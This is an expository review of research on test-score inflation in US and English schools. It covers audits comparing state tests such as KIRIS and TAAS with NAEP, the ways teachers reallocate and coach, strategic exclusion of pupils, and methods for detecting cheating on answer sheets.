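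Reading scores on Test B rose by only one month in three years, compared with six months in mathematics. There was therefore little gain to inflate, which helps explain the lack of a gap. Whatever the schools were doing to raise their mathematics scores, either they weren't doing it in reading or it didn't work there. The earlier falls could mean that the 1986 reading scores were inflated or that later pupils read less well, and the researchers had no third test from those years to settle it.

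The results on the alternate test fit this explanation less well. In reading, pupils scored 7 percentile points, or three months, lower on it than on Test B. That gap is about half the one in mathematics, but it is too large to ignore.

Later summaries make the reading result look clearer than it was. Shepard's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) reports a drop of eight months in mathematics and three in reading on the older commercial test. Those figures match the average across schools, but a few schools with very high Test B scores raised that average. For the median school, the drop was six months in mathematics and zero in reading.

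### Phelps's objections

Nobody outside the research team can repeat this study. Phelps objects that the researchers never named the district or the tests, so a sceptic can't compare the questions on Test B with those on Test C. They presented their findings at a conference, called them preliminary, and covered one grade in one district. Phelps adds that no scholarly journal published them, although many people treat them as proof that high stakes inflate scores. He says that naming the tests wouldn't threaten anyone's privacy. I doubt that, because few large, poor city districts can have switched from one particular test to another in those years, so the tests' names could identify the district.

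He also asks why pupils should do equally well on two separately written tests. Schools change their textbooks and teachers over four years, and one test may include fractions where another has geometry. By Shepard's own figures, one question is worth 2 to 7 percentile points, so a gap of 15 points could come from as few as three questions on topics the pupils hadn't reached. This is a serious objection to the comparison with Test C, but a much weaker one to the comparison with the alternate test, which the researchers built to match both Test B and the district's curriculum framework, though readers have to trust that they succeeded.

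Phelps mainly objects that the study did not control for test security. Commercial tests of the period were often easy to obtain, as in South Carolina. If teachers in the district had seen Test B and taught its actual questions, cheating would have inflated its scores, and we could learn little from the study about ordinary teaching under pressure. In a later article for Nonpartisan Education Review, he claims that every high-stakes test Koretz has identified as inflated had lax security.

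The parallel form provides some evidence that memorised answers and improper help from teachers don't explain the district's high scores. Pupils who had memorised answers to the district's version should have done worse on the parallel form's new questions, but they didn't. Pupils whose teachers had given them extra time or corrected their answer sheets should also have done worse, provided that the researchers ran their own session properly, and they didn't either.

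The comparison with the parallel form doesn't fully settle the question. The researchers acknowledge that having recently taken the test could have raised scores on the parallel form, while low effort or leaked questions could have lowered them. They can't separate these effects. The pupils who took the parallel form were few and unusually high-scoring, so cheating could have been worse elsewhere in the district. Teachers might also have had access to both forms. And because a parallel form has the same format and emphasis as the original, coaching for Test B would raise scores on both, so the match between them is no evidence that the scores were sound.

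Phelps also finds the match suspicious because, he argues, pupils usually try harder when a test counts. If the parallel form made no difference, he suggests, Test B may have had no real stakes. But the pressure in this district was on schools and teachers, and eight-year-olds had little personal reason to try harder on one test than the other.

Koretz told Education Week's *Question & Answer* (1991) that the "only one possible explanation" was that teachers had tailored their lessons to the district's test. That claim is too strong for a study with no control for security and two secret tests. In mathematics, tailored teaching is still the most likely explanation, because two different tests, one with matched content, showed similar gaps, and the parallel form showed no sign of leaked questions. The researchers planned to add results from other sites, but the 1991 paper can't show how common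 such gaps were outside this district.

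## Do the gains of whole states and cities appear on other tests?

Kentucky's results from the 1990s are the standard example of scores that rose across a whole state on one test but not on others. A 1990 reform act made a new test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), central to the state's school policy. According to FairTest's *Kentucky's Assessment Program*, pupils mostly wrote their own answers instead of picking from a list. The state paid rewards to schools whose scores rose enough and could take over schools whose scores fell or repeatedly failed to rise.

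*The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, a 1998 report by Koretz and Sheila Barron for the research institute RAND, compares KIRIS with NAEP and with the ACT, a college entrance exam. Between 1992 and 1994, Kentucky fourth-graders' reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on KIRIS but fell slightly on NAEP. A gain that large would move a pupil from the middle of the 1992 distribution to about its 77th percentile. In mathematics, scores rose on both tests, but the gains were roughly four times as large on KIRIS.

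The ACT is a useful second check because pupils who want a college place have a strong reason to try hard on it. Kentucky's average ACT score stayed flat through the 1990s while the national average rose slightly, according to the Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*, which is critical of the reform. But pupils choose whether to take the ACT, so a state's average can also stay flat because weaker pupils have started taking it.

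Kentucky's teachers doubted that the first gains came mainly from learning. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), they attributed the gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Familiarity probably matters most in a test's first years. Pupils who had never seen a KIRIS question would have scored below their real ability in 1992, and part of the rise by 1994 would have come from removing that handicap. That part of the rise should not have continued for long, but it would still be a mistake to read it as an improvement in reading skill.

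In 1995, a national panel that included Koretz concluded that the gains were exaggerated, but Kentucky's education commissioner rejected that conclusion, Education Week reported. Two years later, the state announced gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, and a spokeswoman said officials were "real happy" with five years of progress (White, 1997, *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*).

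Kentucky's defenders got better evidence in 1998, when the state's fourth-graders scored higher in reading on NAEP than in 1994. Critics pointed out that Kentucky had excluded 10% of pupils from NAEP in 1998, up from 4% in 1994. If scores follow a bell curve and the excluded pupils were the weakest in both years, that change alone would raise the average by about 0.1 standard deviations. A researcher funded by the US Department of Education then compared the excluded pupils with similar pupils who had taken the state's own reading test. Hoff (1999) reported in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* that the researcher concluded the NAEP gain was as large as first announced.

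That check used the state test only to estimate how weak the excluded pupils were, and inflation would not distort that estimate much. So Kentucky's pupils probably did read better by 1998. But this doesn't show that the state test's gains from 1992 to 1994 were real, because NAEP showed no improvement in those years.

Kentucky's results also weaken the idea that score inflation is limited to multiple-choice tests, because schools there raised scores on written answers without a matching rise on other tests.

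### The Texas miracle

Texas had a more conventional test and even more famous gains. Students had to pass the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS) to graduate from high school, and the scores affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. After the state fully introduced the program in 1994, scores rose so fast that people spoke of a "Texas miracle".

In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues at RAND (2000) compared gains in Texas on the state test, TAAS, with gains on the national test, NAEP. They measured the gains in effect sizes to avoid the problems with pass rates.

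Fourth-grade reading gives the cleanest comparison, because both tests cover 1994 to 1998. White pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more than white pupils on TAAS, up to 0.49, but as one group they gained only 0.15 on NAEP. For scale, Klein and colleagues cite a Tennessee study in which third-graders in small classes outscored those in large classes in reading by about 0.25. Pupils nationwide improved on NAEP by about as much as Texas pupils did over those four years.

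Texas did better on NAEP in fourth-grade mathematics. Its pupils gained between 0.25 and 0.43, depending on the group, well above the national gain. Their TAAS gains were much larger. In eighth-grade mathematics, the TAAS gains were again very large, but the NAEP gains were only slightly above the national ones.

In the two mathematics comparisons, unlike the reading comparison, the tests cover different periods. NAEP tested mathematics in 1992 and 1996, and the TAAS figures run from 1994 to 1998, so only two of the four years overlap. If Texas pupils learned mathematics faster after 1996, the improvement would raise the TAAS gain but not the NAEP gain. Half of the NAEP period also came before the full testing program, so the program can't have caused the whole NAEP gain.

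Exclusions may have raised Texas's NAEP scores as well. Klein and colleagues cite evidence from Walter Haney, a critic of the Texas system, that Texas was excluding more pupils with disabilities while the country as a whole was excluding fewer. More Texas pupils were also dropping out or repeating a grade, which has a similar effect.

### Two RAND reports on the same state

A few months earlier, David Grissmer and other researchers at RAND had published a report much more favorable to Texas. After allowing for pupils' family backgrounds, they found that Texas had higher NAEP scores than most other states, and some readers credited the state's accountability system.

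The two reports are compatible. Grissmer compared states after adjusting for demographics, while Klein checked whether the gains on TAAS also appeared on NAEP. Klein and colleagues also compared Texas fourth-graders in 1992 with Texas eighth-graders in 1996. The two groups came from the same cohort but were not the same children, because NAEP draws a new sample each time.

| NAEP mathematics | Texas, 4th grade, 1992 | US, 4th grade, 1992 | Texas gain by 8th grade | US gain by 8th grade |
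|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pupils | 229 | 227 | 56 | 54 |
| Black pupils | 199 | 192 | 50 | 50 |
| Hispanic pupils | 209 | 201 | 47 | 49 |

Texas pupils started ahead of similar pupils elsewhere, as Grissmer's findings would suggest, and then improved at the national rate. The fourth-graders of 1992 already had their lead two years before TAAS was fully in place, so it is hard to credit the full program for it. The pattern was the same in reading, where Texas pupils gained one point less than the national average in each group between 1994 and 1998. Klein and colleagues couldn't repeat this analysis with TAAS because the state didn't put scores from different grades on a common scale.

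### Was the racial gap closing?

State officials were proudest of the progress of black and Hispanic pupils. On TAAS, the gap between black and white pupils started out smaller than on NAEP and shrank quickly. By 1998 it was about half the NAEP gap, which had grown slightly since 1994, to one standard deviation in fourth-grade reading. The gap between Hispanic and white pupils also shrank on TAAS but grew on NAEP.

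Klein and colleagues suspected that test preparation had inflated TAAS scores. Texas published the questions after each sitting, and the next year's questions closely resembled them in wording, graphics and content. Some schools hired outside contractors to prepare pupils. Another survey had found that teachers spent more time on test preparation in low-scoring schools, which had more poor and minority pupils. If preparation did inflate scores, it would have inflated those of black and Hispanic pupils most, and the gap between them and white pupils would have appeared to close even though they had not caught up.

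An easy test would also narrow the gap somewhat, because pupils who already answer nearly every question correctly have no room to improve while others move up. A group of Texas schools that the researchers studied separately shows signs of this. About two-thirds of the pupils there were poor enough for subsidised lunches, yet 9% of them got at least 95% of the TAAS mathematics questions right. Such a ceiling could explain part of the narrowing gap between groups, but it also holds down the overall gain on TAAS, which makes the faster rise on that test harder to explain.

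### Twenty schools with an odd pattern

The RAND team first became suspicious of TAAS while working on something else. In spring 1997, a few weeks after about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 schools had taken TAAS, the team gave them three other tests: a mathematics test with open-ended questions, a multiple-choice science test, and a test in which pupils carried out science experiments and wrote up their results.

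Pupils who did well on one of RAND's tests tended to do well on the others, with correlations of around 0.55. The correlations between school averages were higher, from 0.71 to 0.88, as is usual for averages. Schools with more low-income pupils had lower averages on all three tests.

The results for TAAS were different. Individual pupils' scores on TAAS mathematics and RAND's mathematics test had a correlation of 0.46, which is a little low for two tests of the same subject. For school averages the correlation was only 0.02, so a school's result on the state test was almost no help in predicting its result on RAND's. The usual link between poverty and scores was also missing, because schools with the most poor pupils had higher TAAS mathematics averages than schools with a middling share of poor pupils.

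You would expect this if some schools, especially the poorest, had prepared for TAAS much more intensively than others. Equal inflation everywhere would not have changed the schools' ranking, as Koretz's point about correlations implies. But with only 20 schools, even if they had been a random sample, a measured correlation of 0.02 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to just under 0.5. The schools all came from one part of Texas and weren't chosen to represent the state, and two of the three comparison tests were in science. Klein and colleagues said they were reluctant to draw conclusions from these schools, and the statewide comparison with NAEP doesn't depend on them.

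Texas had also tried its own outside check, and the check's weaknesses show what an audit needs. In 1999 the state's education agency gave a national commercial test to a sample of pupils, who scored slightly above the national norm in most subjects. But each participating school chose which classes took the test, and the agency didn't publish those pupils' TAAS averages, so nobody could tell whether the schools had picked their best classes. One year's results also can't show whether pupils had improved.

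### Did the two tests simply measure different things?

Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* objected that pupils would naturally improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a generic one. It also judged Klein's evidence far too thin to condemn TAAS. Part of this criticism is mistaken, because it treats the 20 schools as a main support for conclusions that the RAND team declined to draw from them. The point about curriculum is stronger, because the researchers hadn't compared the content of TAAS and NAEP in detail. They answered it by asking how different reading and mathematics could be in Texas from the rest of the country.

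In a 2007 study of several states, Brian Jacob examined results on individual TAAS and NAEP questions. He found that differences in the skills and question formats on the two tests explained why Texas fourth-graders improved more on TAAS than on NAEP, but not why eighth-graders did. Thiessen and colleagues cite Jacob among researchers who ruled out such differences, but that is accurate only for the eighth-graders.

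The fourth-grade result supports the defenders of TAAS, but less strongly than it seems to. Differences in skills and format would also explain the gap if it came from reallocation or coaching. Jacob's analysis therefore shows where the extra gains were, but not whether they were valid.

### Chicago

Jacob had already studied a city where the stakes changed on a known date. In 1996 Chicago began holding back pupils who scored too low on a commercial test and putting schools with poor results on probation. Chicago pupils also took a state test that mattered much less to them and their teachers. Jacob circulated the study in 2002 and published it in 2005.

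After the policy began, scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply relative to both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. The policy produced no comparable improvement on the state test among younger pupils. Jacob's analysis of individual questions suggested that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from greater effort.

The comparisons in Kentucky and Texas show that two tests disagreed, but they include no period without high stakes. Chicago's scores from before 1996 provide one, so it is much harder to blame the disagreement there on a long-standing difference between the tests. Effort remains a complication, because children who may have to repeat a grade will probably concentrate harder on the test that decides it.

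### Keeping pass marks out of it

Much public argument about state tests concerns how high states set their standards, which is a different problem from score inflation. In 2025, for example, Kansas changed the score ranges it uses to report results. Some parents complained that the state was lowering its standards, and the education policy analyst Christy Hovanetz agreed in EdSurge's *Student Scores in Math, Science, Reading Slide Again on Nation’s Report Card* (2025). Even if they are right, changing the ranges does not inflate the underlying scores.

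States can also raise their standard for proficiency. In 2013–14, the share of Kentucky fourth-graders rated proficient in reading was 18 percentage points higher on the state's test than on NAEP, according to Northern Kentucky Tribune's *National organizations say Kentucky is among handful of states with reliable test scores*. The gap in eighth-grade mathematics was 15 points. Both gaps were about half what they had been before Kentucky introduced harder tests. In more than half of the states, the gaps exceeded 30 points. These figures show that Kentucky's definition of "proficient" had moved closer to NAEP's, but not whether the gains on its tests were real.

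Score inflation can even make a state appear to have lowered its pass mark. Researchers regularly match each state's pass mark to the NAEP score that the same share of pupils exceed. Suppose 60% of a state's pupils pass its test, and 60% score above 220 on NAEP. Two years later, 64% pass the state test, but NAEP scores haven't changed. The NAEP score that 64% of pupils exceed might be 216, so the state appears to have lowered its pass mark by four NAEP points, although it has changed neither the pass mark nor the test. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) points out that this kind of drift is indirect evidence that state scores are rising faster than NAEP scores.

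One of the best-known arguments about No Child Left Behind did not separate the two problems. Bruce Fuller and colleagues (2007) compared fourth-graders' results on state tests and NAEP from 1992 to 2006 and found that the gap between the two had grown since 2001. But they relied largely on percentages of proficient pupils, so part of the gap could come from where each state set its cutoff for proficiency.

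In England, too, results on the national tests for 11-year-olds improved more than results on other tests. The share of pupils who reached the expected level in English rose from about half in 1995 to about three-quarters in 2000, while newspapers printed league tables of schools. In 2004 Peter Tymms, an education researcher at Durham University, compared the official results with other tests and found a much smaller improvement in reading. The Statistics Commission, a public watchdog, agreed the next year that the official results substantially overstated the improvement, but concluded that standards had risen somewhat. Part of the excess arose because the English pass mark had become easier to reach, so only the rest could be due to teachers preparing pupils for the test.

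### State tests and NAEP since 2009

The August 2026 version of *Two Watches* is the broadest recent comparison. It covers reading and mathematics in fourth and eighth grade, in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 2009 to 2024. The researchers discarded every two-year period in which a state changed its test scale or pass marks, and they estimated the average and spread of all the scores from the number of pupils in each of several score bands. Changes in pass marks should therefore not explain their results.

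They also looked for test changes that their records had missed. They rechecked the state's documents wherever the state and NAEP trends differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations. They mixed in cases where the two trends nearly agreed, and read the documents without knowing which cases were which. They found a few unrecorded test changes, all in cases with large differences. Because they rechecked only the extremes, some smaller undetected changes may remain in the data.

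On average, state scores rose about 0.05 standard deviations more than NAEP scores over two years. In an earlier draft from May 2026, reardon and colleagues break this average down by period.

| Period | Average change on state tests | Average change on NAEP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | +0.094 | +0.038 | 0.056 |
| 2011–13 | +0.043 | +0.045 | −0.001 |
| 2013–15 | +0.084 | −0.001 | 0.085 |
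| 2015–17 | +0.033 | −0.007 | 0.040 |
| 2017–19 | +0.038 | −0.018 | 0.055 |
| 2019–22 | −0.154 | −0.126 | −0.028 |
| 2022–24 | +0.050 | −0.002 | 0.052 |

In the most recent period, the average state's own test showed a modest recovery from the pandemic, while NAEP showed none. The figure for 2013–15 deserves little weight because so many states were replacing their tests that only 26 comparisons remained. In 2011–13, the average changes on state tests and NAEP did not differ.

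During the pandemic the pattern reversed, and scores fell slightly further on state tests than on NAEP. That period lasted three years instead of two, and the researchers left it out of their main estimates because changes during the pandemic were so unusual. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that some of the earlier inflation disappeared when schools closed and test preparation stopped.

The draft also gives the average difference by subject. From 2015 onwards, excluding the pandemic period, it was 0.061 in reading and 0.038 in mathematics in fourth grade, and 0.053 and 0.044 in eighth grade. The older research found more inflation in mathematics, but here the difference is slightly larger in reading. Many states now test English language arts more broadly, including writing, which NAEP's reading test doesn't cover, so some of the difference in reading could reflect progress in writing.

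Earlier studies found larger differences. reardon and colleagues report that Jacob's 2007 study put the average at 0.08 standard deviations over two years in four states during the 1990s, and that Andrew Ho found the same figure for 26 states between 2003 and 2005. The Texas reading results for white pupils are equivalent to 0.09 over two years. The studies cover different states and use different methods, so they don't establish that inflation has since fallen by a third. The first years of KIRIS look extreme beside all of these, so Kentucky shows that severe inflation can happen but is a poor guide to its usual size.

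We also can't infer much about any single state from an average difference of 0.05. NAEP tests only about 1,750 pupils per subject and grade in each state, so its two-year changes are noisy. Reardon and colleagues estimate the reliability of these changes at 0.45, which means that more than half of the variation in them is error. In the May draft, the typical error in one state's two-year NAEP change is nearly as large as the average difference between the two kinds of test.

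State results still have some value, however. After allowing for error, the researchers estimate a correlation of 0.74 to 0.83 between two-year changes on state tests and on NAEP. The May draft had put it at 0.47 for the whole period, before the researchers had fully dealt with errors in linking one year's state test to the next. On the newer estimate, states that improve most on their own tests generally improve most on NAEP too, although their NAEP gains are smaller than the gains they report.

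The study describes the difference without settling its cause. It lists several possible causes, including teaching to the test, selective exclusion of pupils, cheating, and real progress on material that NAEP doesn't cover. Different content alone could push the difference in either direction, so something must explain why it nearly always favors state tests. Pressure on teachers is the obvious candidate, though in Kevin Carey's view extra progress on the state's own standards would count as success. The averages can't show which explanation is right, and Jacob's work on Texas suggests that each may be right for some grades.

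### The main comparisons

Gains are in standard deviations unless the table gives another measure.

| Case | Gain on the high-stakes test | Gain on the audit test | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 4th-grade reading, 1992–94 | About 0.75 | Slight fall on NAEP | KIRIS was new, so part of the rise may be one-off familiarity |
| Texas, 4th-grade reading, 1994–98 | 0.31 to 0.49 | 0.13 to 0.15 on NAEP | The tests may differ in content and format |
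| Texas, 4th-grade mathematics | Well above the NAEP gain, 1994–98 | 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, 1992–96 | Only two of the four years overlap |
| Chicago, younger pupils, after 1996 | Sharp rise | No comparable rise on the state test | Pupils may have tried harder on the test that counted |
| England, English at age 11, 1995–2000 | Share at the expected level rose from about half to three-quarters | Much smaller improvement in reading | The pass mark became easier to reach |
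| Average US state, 2022–24 | 0.050 | −0.002 on NAEP | Some of the difference may be real progress on state curricula |

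## How do schools raise scores without raising learning?

An audit can show that scores have risen faster than learning, but not what happened in classrooms. To find out, researchers have surveyed teachers, compared test papers from one year to the next and searched answer sheets for signs of tampering. In 2001, Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton divided teachers' responses to high-stakes tests into seven types, a classification that Koretz and Hamilton used again in a 2006 handbook chapter.

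| Response | Example | Is the gain real? |
|---|---|---|
| More teaching time | A school adds half an hour of mathematics a day | Yes, if pupils spend it on mathematics rather than on the test |
| Harder work | A teacher marks more homework and explains the mistakes | Yes |
| Better teaching | A teacher finds a clearer way to explain fractions | Yes |
| Reallocation | A class drops graphs to practise equations | It depends how much graphs matter to the people using the scores |
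| Alignment | A district rewrites its course to match the state's standards | It depends what the new course leaves out |
| Coaching | Pupils learn to spot the right answer from its wording | Usually not |
| Cheating | A teacher corrects the answer sheets | No |

Supporters of accountability hope for more lesson time, more effort and better teaching, and Koretz expects all three to produce real gains, at least up to a point. But time added to one subject has to be taken from something else. If a school adds half an hour of mathematics by cutting science, the mathematics score is still accurate, because pupils did learn more mathematics. But a parent who uses that score to judge the whole school will be misled, because pupils learned less science.

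### Moving time within a subject

New York's old eighth-grade curriculum included two algebra standards. One required pupils to use algebra to find the angles that intersecting lines form, and the other required them to understand that the same numerical information can appear in arithmetic, in algebra or on a graph. The curriculum didn't rank them by importance. Koretz found that the state tested the angles standard six times in the first four years of its testing program and never tested the other.

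A teacher who noticed this could move a week of lessons from the untested standard to the angles, and pupils' scores would then be higher than their knowledge of algebra justified.

The same thing can happen in English. Over five years, about 12% of the marks on New York's eighth-grade English tests were for interpreting features such as characters, plot and setting, and about 2% were for evaluating whether a text's information and ideas were accurate and valid. A teacher who wanted to raise scores would spend far more time on characters than on teaching pupils to spot a bad argument, although many parents and employers might prefer the opposite.

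Reallocation can also improve learning. If a teacher cuts the time spent on Roman numerals from a month to a day to make room for percentages, the pupils learn more useful mathematics.

Alignment also raises the question of what gets dropped, but district and state officials often decide this instead of the teacher. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, a review of Koretz's later book *The Testing Charade*, mentions a Massachusetts district that told its Algebra I teachers which content would be on the test. Koretz worried about what those teachers would leave out, while the reviewer worried about what they might leave out without that guidance, and about pupils whose teachers would handle the freedom badly. Both worries are reasonable, because the list could improve lessons for the pupils of a disorganised teacher and narrow them for the pupils of a good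 one. Both groups' test scores would rise.

Sometimes the test developers themselves publish which standards a test will emphasize. PARCC, one of two groups of states that developed tests for the Common Core (a set of standards that most states adopted around 2010), sorted the standards into major, supporting and additional clusters. It said the major clusters should make up most of the test and the additional ones very little. That does no harm if everyone who uses the scores agrees with PARCC's ranking. Koretz doubts that they do, because different kinds of colleges and employers want different things.

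### Answering correctly without understanding

Coaching means preparing pupils for incidental features of a test, such as its question format or the details of its marking scheme. Koretz cites an example from a test-preparation book for the Massachusetts exams. Pythagoras's theorem lets pupils work out the longest side of a right-angled triangle by adding the squares of the other two sides and taking the square root. Many exam questions use triangles whose sides are all whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, or multiples of these, and the book suggested memorising the most common sets. A pupil who has done so can see shorter sides of 6 and 8 and write 10 without squaring anything, but will be stuck if the shorter sides are 4 and 6.

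Over four years, New York asked seventh-graders five questions about comparing numbers in scientific notation, and four of them asked for the largest of four such numbers. Koretz describes a way to answer these without understanding exponents. Pupils look for the largest exponent and, if two choices tie, pick the one with the larger number in front. Given 3.2 × 10⁵, 7.1 × 10⁴, 4.6 × 10⁵ and 9.9 × 10³, they would correctly choose 4.6 × 10⁵. But a pupil who knows only this method might well think that 10⁻⁴ is larger than 10⁻², because 4 is larger than 2.

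A correct answer is weaker evidence of understanding after coaching than after reallocation. A pupil who has spent extra weeks on angles can find angles, and the only mistake would be to assume that the pupil knows other topics equally well. But if a pupil has been coached to pick the largest power of ten, a correct answer doesn't show that the pupil understands scientific notation. To detect coaching, a researcher has to ask about the same topic in a different way, since adding questions on neglected topics won't reveal it.

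Some coaching makes scores more accurate by getting students used to an unfamiliar format, as may have happened in the first years of Kentucky's KIRIS test. Koretz thinks such cases are rare and that coaching usually inflates scores or wastes time.

### What teachers say about their own gains

Teachers report in many surveys that they reallocate, giving less time to untested material or dropping it. The evidence on coaching is thinner, partly because few researchers have looked at the small details of particular tests that coaching would exploit. Koretz still considers it clear that coaching happens, because many studies have found teachers copying the test's question formats and marking schemes in their lessons.

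Kentucky's teachers attributed their schools' early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Their answers deserve some weight because they had little reason to belittle their own schools' results, unless they wanted to discredit the program.

Teachers in Maryland were more positive about their state's test, though they were answering a different question. *Perceived Effects of the Maryland School Performance Assessment Program* (Koretz, Mitchell and colleagues, 1996) surveyed the state's teachers and principals. Large majorities of both groups said the program had been at least somewhat successful in improving instruction. Teachers widely supported it as a tool of reform but had mixed views of it as a test.

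The two surveys are compatible. A new test can lead teachers both to assign more writing and to drill pupils on its marking scheme, and a teacher who does both could honestly report that instruction had improved and that much of the gain came from preparation. Neither survey can be used to work out how much of a score gain came from each, because teachers can't observe how their pupils would have done without the drilling.

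### Tests that repeat themselves

Teachers can't reallocate or coach effectively unless they can guess what will be on the next test. Koretz told Education Week that they need to know something about this year's test, not just past ones. If each year's questions were drawn at random from the whole subject, old papers wouldn't show teachers which topics to skip. Scores become inflated only if parts of the test recur from year to year, teachers notice, and they have some way to take advantage of it.

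Holcombe, Jennings and Koretz (2013) studied repetition in state tests. They found that New York's eighth-grade test skipped about two-fifths of the state's mathematics standards. That figure understates the problem, because the tested standards carried very unequal weight. On the Massachusetts tenth-grade test, a single standard consistently supplied 15% or more of the marks.

Test writers can narrow the subject further when they choose how to ask about a standard. They might test the slope of a line in words, in algebra or with a graph. If they always use a graph, and the line always rises from left to right, pupils can get full marks without ever having seen a negative slope.

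One of the two standards that New York tested most often in eighth grade was about using percentages for things like tax, interest and sale prices. The state asked 12 questions on it in five years. In 11 of them, pupils got an amount and a percentage, and had to work out either the percentage of the amount or the new total. For example, if a $50 coat carried 8% tax, pupils would have to find the tax ($4) or the full price ($54). Only one question involved finding a percentage change. A class could therefore do very well on the percentage questions without knowing how to work out that a rise from $50 to $54 is 8%.

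Some test questions were nearly identical, such as four that New York asked over five years about how to measure mass. Koretz points out that pupils could answer them by matching the words "measure" and "mass" in the question with the word "scale" in the answer.

Jennings and Bearak (2014) found a similar pattern in three states' mathematics and English tests. The tests left out some standards year after year, and a few standards typically accounted for a large share of the marks. This fits their finding that pupils gained more on heavily weighted material, although teachers might spend more time on that material anyway because it is more important.

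Repeating a question's form seems to matter as well as repeating its content. Koretz cites a 2004 study by Morley, Bridgeman and Lawless, which found that people generally did better on close variants of a question than on questions that had similar content but looked less alike.

Testing agencies have several reasons to use similar questions from year to year. Adapting a question that has worked before is faster and cheaper than inventing one. Unfamiliar questions on a high-stakes test can also bring furious complaints from teachers and parents, and Koretz has heard state officials worry about this while planning new tests. Similar questions also reduce the random error in comparisons between years. This is a clear benefit when stakes are low, but Koretz argues that under high stakes the more precise estimates are often badly wrong.

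Teachers can easily find out what repeats on a test. New York published all its questions after using them once, and teachers elsewhere can learn the patterns from experience, commercial practice books and materials from state and local education agencies. Some teachers use this knowledge more than others. Koretz's research suggests that inflation varies systematically with the characteristics of pupils and schools, so it can distort comparisons between schools as well as trends over time.

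### Pupils just below the pass mark

Schools can also raise the published result by choosing which pupils to help. For example, a teacher with a class of 30 and a pass mark of 60 might have time to tutor only three pupils. Without tutoring, three pupils would score 58 and three others would score 30. If the teacher tutors the stronger three and each gains 3 points, they all pass. The pass rate rises by 10 percentage points, though the class average rises by only 0.3 points. If the teacher tutors the weaker three instead and each gains 20 points, the class average rises by 2 points, but the pass rate doesn't change because all three still fail.

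American teachers call pupils near the passing mark "bubble kids". Jennifer Booher-Jennings studied a Texas elementary school in 2005 where teachers classed pupils as safe, worth helping or hopeless, and gave most of the extra help to the middle group.

Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach (2010) compared Chicago pupils who took a test after its results began to carry consequences with earlier pupils who had similar starting scores and took the same test before then. They made this comparison for the city's own 1996 policy and for No Child Left Behind, which attached consequences to the Illinois state test in 2002. Both times, pupils in the middle of the distribution scored noticeably higher than their predecessors, while the weakest pupils gained little or nothing. The pass marks differed between grades and years, and the pattern of gains suggested that teachers had given more attention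 to pupils near whichever mark applied.

The pupils in the middle may have learned more, so this isn't always the kind of inflation an audit would detect. The error is treating a higher pass rate as evidence that pupils in general have improved. Average scores and measures of each pupil's progress don't have this particular flaw. Ho and Polikoff report that many states, though not most, now use average scores or indices that reflect more than the pass mark, and that 47 states and Washington, D.C., include some measure of growth. But the percentage of proficient pupils still plays a major part in state ratings, and Ho and Polikoff think it may still drive what educators do.

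### Who sits the test

A school can also raise its average by testing fewer weak pupils. In Texas in the 1990s, schools could exempt some pupils with disabilities from the state test, and exempted pupils didn't count towards the school's rating. Julie Berry Cullen and Randall Reback (2006) used the rating rules to identify the schools with the most to gain from exemptions. They then checked whether exemptions rose more in those schools and among the groups of pupils whose results mattered most. They found what they called a moderate degree of strategic behaviour.

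David Figlio (2006) found similar behaviour in how schools in several Florida districts punished pupils. He collected 41,803 incidents, such as fights, in which a school had suspended two pupils and for which he had both pupils' test scores from the previous year. Throughout the year, schools on average gave the lower-scoring pupil the longer suspension, which may have been because weaker pupils had worse disciplinary records. But the difference grew substantially around the days of the state test, and only in grades that took it. Worse records can't easily explain that pattern, because they would count against pupils in every month and grade.

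When a school excludes weak pupils, the remaining pupils' scores may be accurate, but the school's average is misleading because it describes a different group from the one people have in mind. Federal law tries to prevent this by requiring states to test 95% of pupils. Ho and Polikoff say that, under the current law, states most commonly give missing pupils a score of zero. A school that keeps a weak pupil at home then doesn't raise its pass rate, because the absent pupil counts as a failure, and it lowers its average score. Giving zeros doesn't address pupils who stop counting for other reasons, such as dropping out.

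### Cheating

To estimate how many teachers cheat, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003) searched answer sheets from Chicago's third- to seventh-grade classes between 1993 and 2000 for two signs that a teacher or administrator had tampered with a class's results.

One sign of cheating was an unlikely pattern of answers. A teacher with only a few minutes to alter the answer sheets may fill in the same run of questions for many pupils. Suppose each pupil has an even chance of getting any one of six hard questions right. About one pupil in 64 would get all six right, so a class of 25 would usually have none or one. Fifteen would be very unlikely by chance. The pupils might have had a good lesson on that topic, though, so Jacob and Levitt also checked whether they got hard questions right and easy ones wrong more often than other pupils with the same total score.

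The other sign was a class whose scores jumped in one year and then improved very little, or fell, the next. Pupils should keep most of what they have really learned when they move to a new teacher, so a gain that disappears suggests that the previous teacher changed their answers. Either sign can appear by chance, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how often both would appear in the same class without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. They concluded that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year.

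Chicago then let them test the method. In 2002 the district retested more than a hundred classes a few weeks after the official exam, under tighter security. Scores fell by about a full grade on average in classes the method had flagged, but hardly changed in classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers. The method had therefore distinguished good teaching from tampering.

Cheating can be widespread. In 2011, state investigators in Georgia reported cheating in 44 of the 56 Atlanta schools they examined and named 178 teachers and principals. Some had changed wrong answers to right ones, which left unusual numbers of erasures on the answer sheets. A jury convicted 11 former employees of racketeering in 2015.

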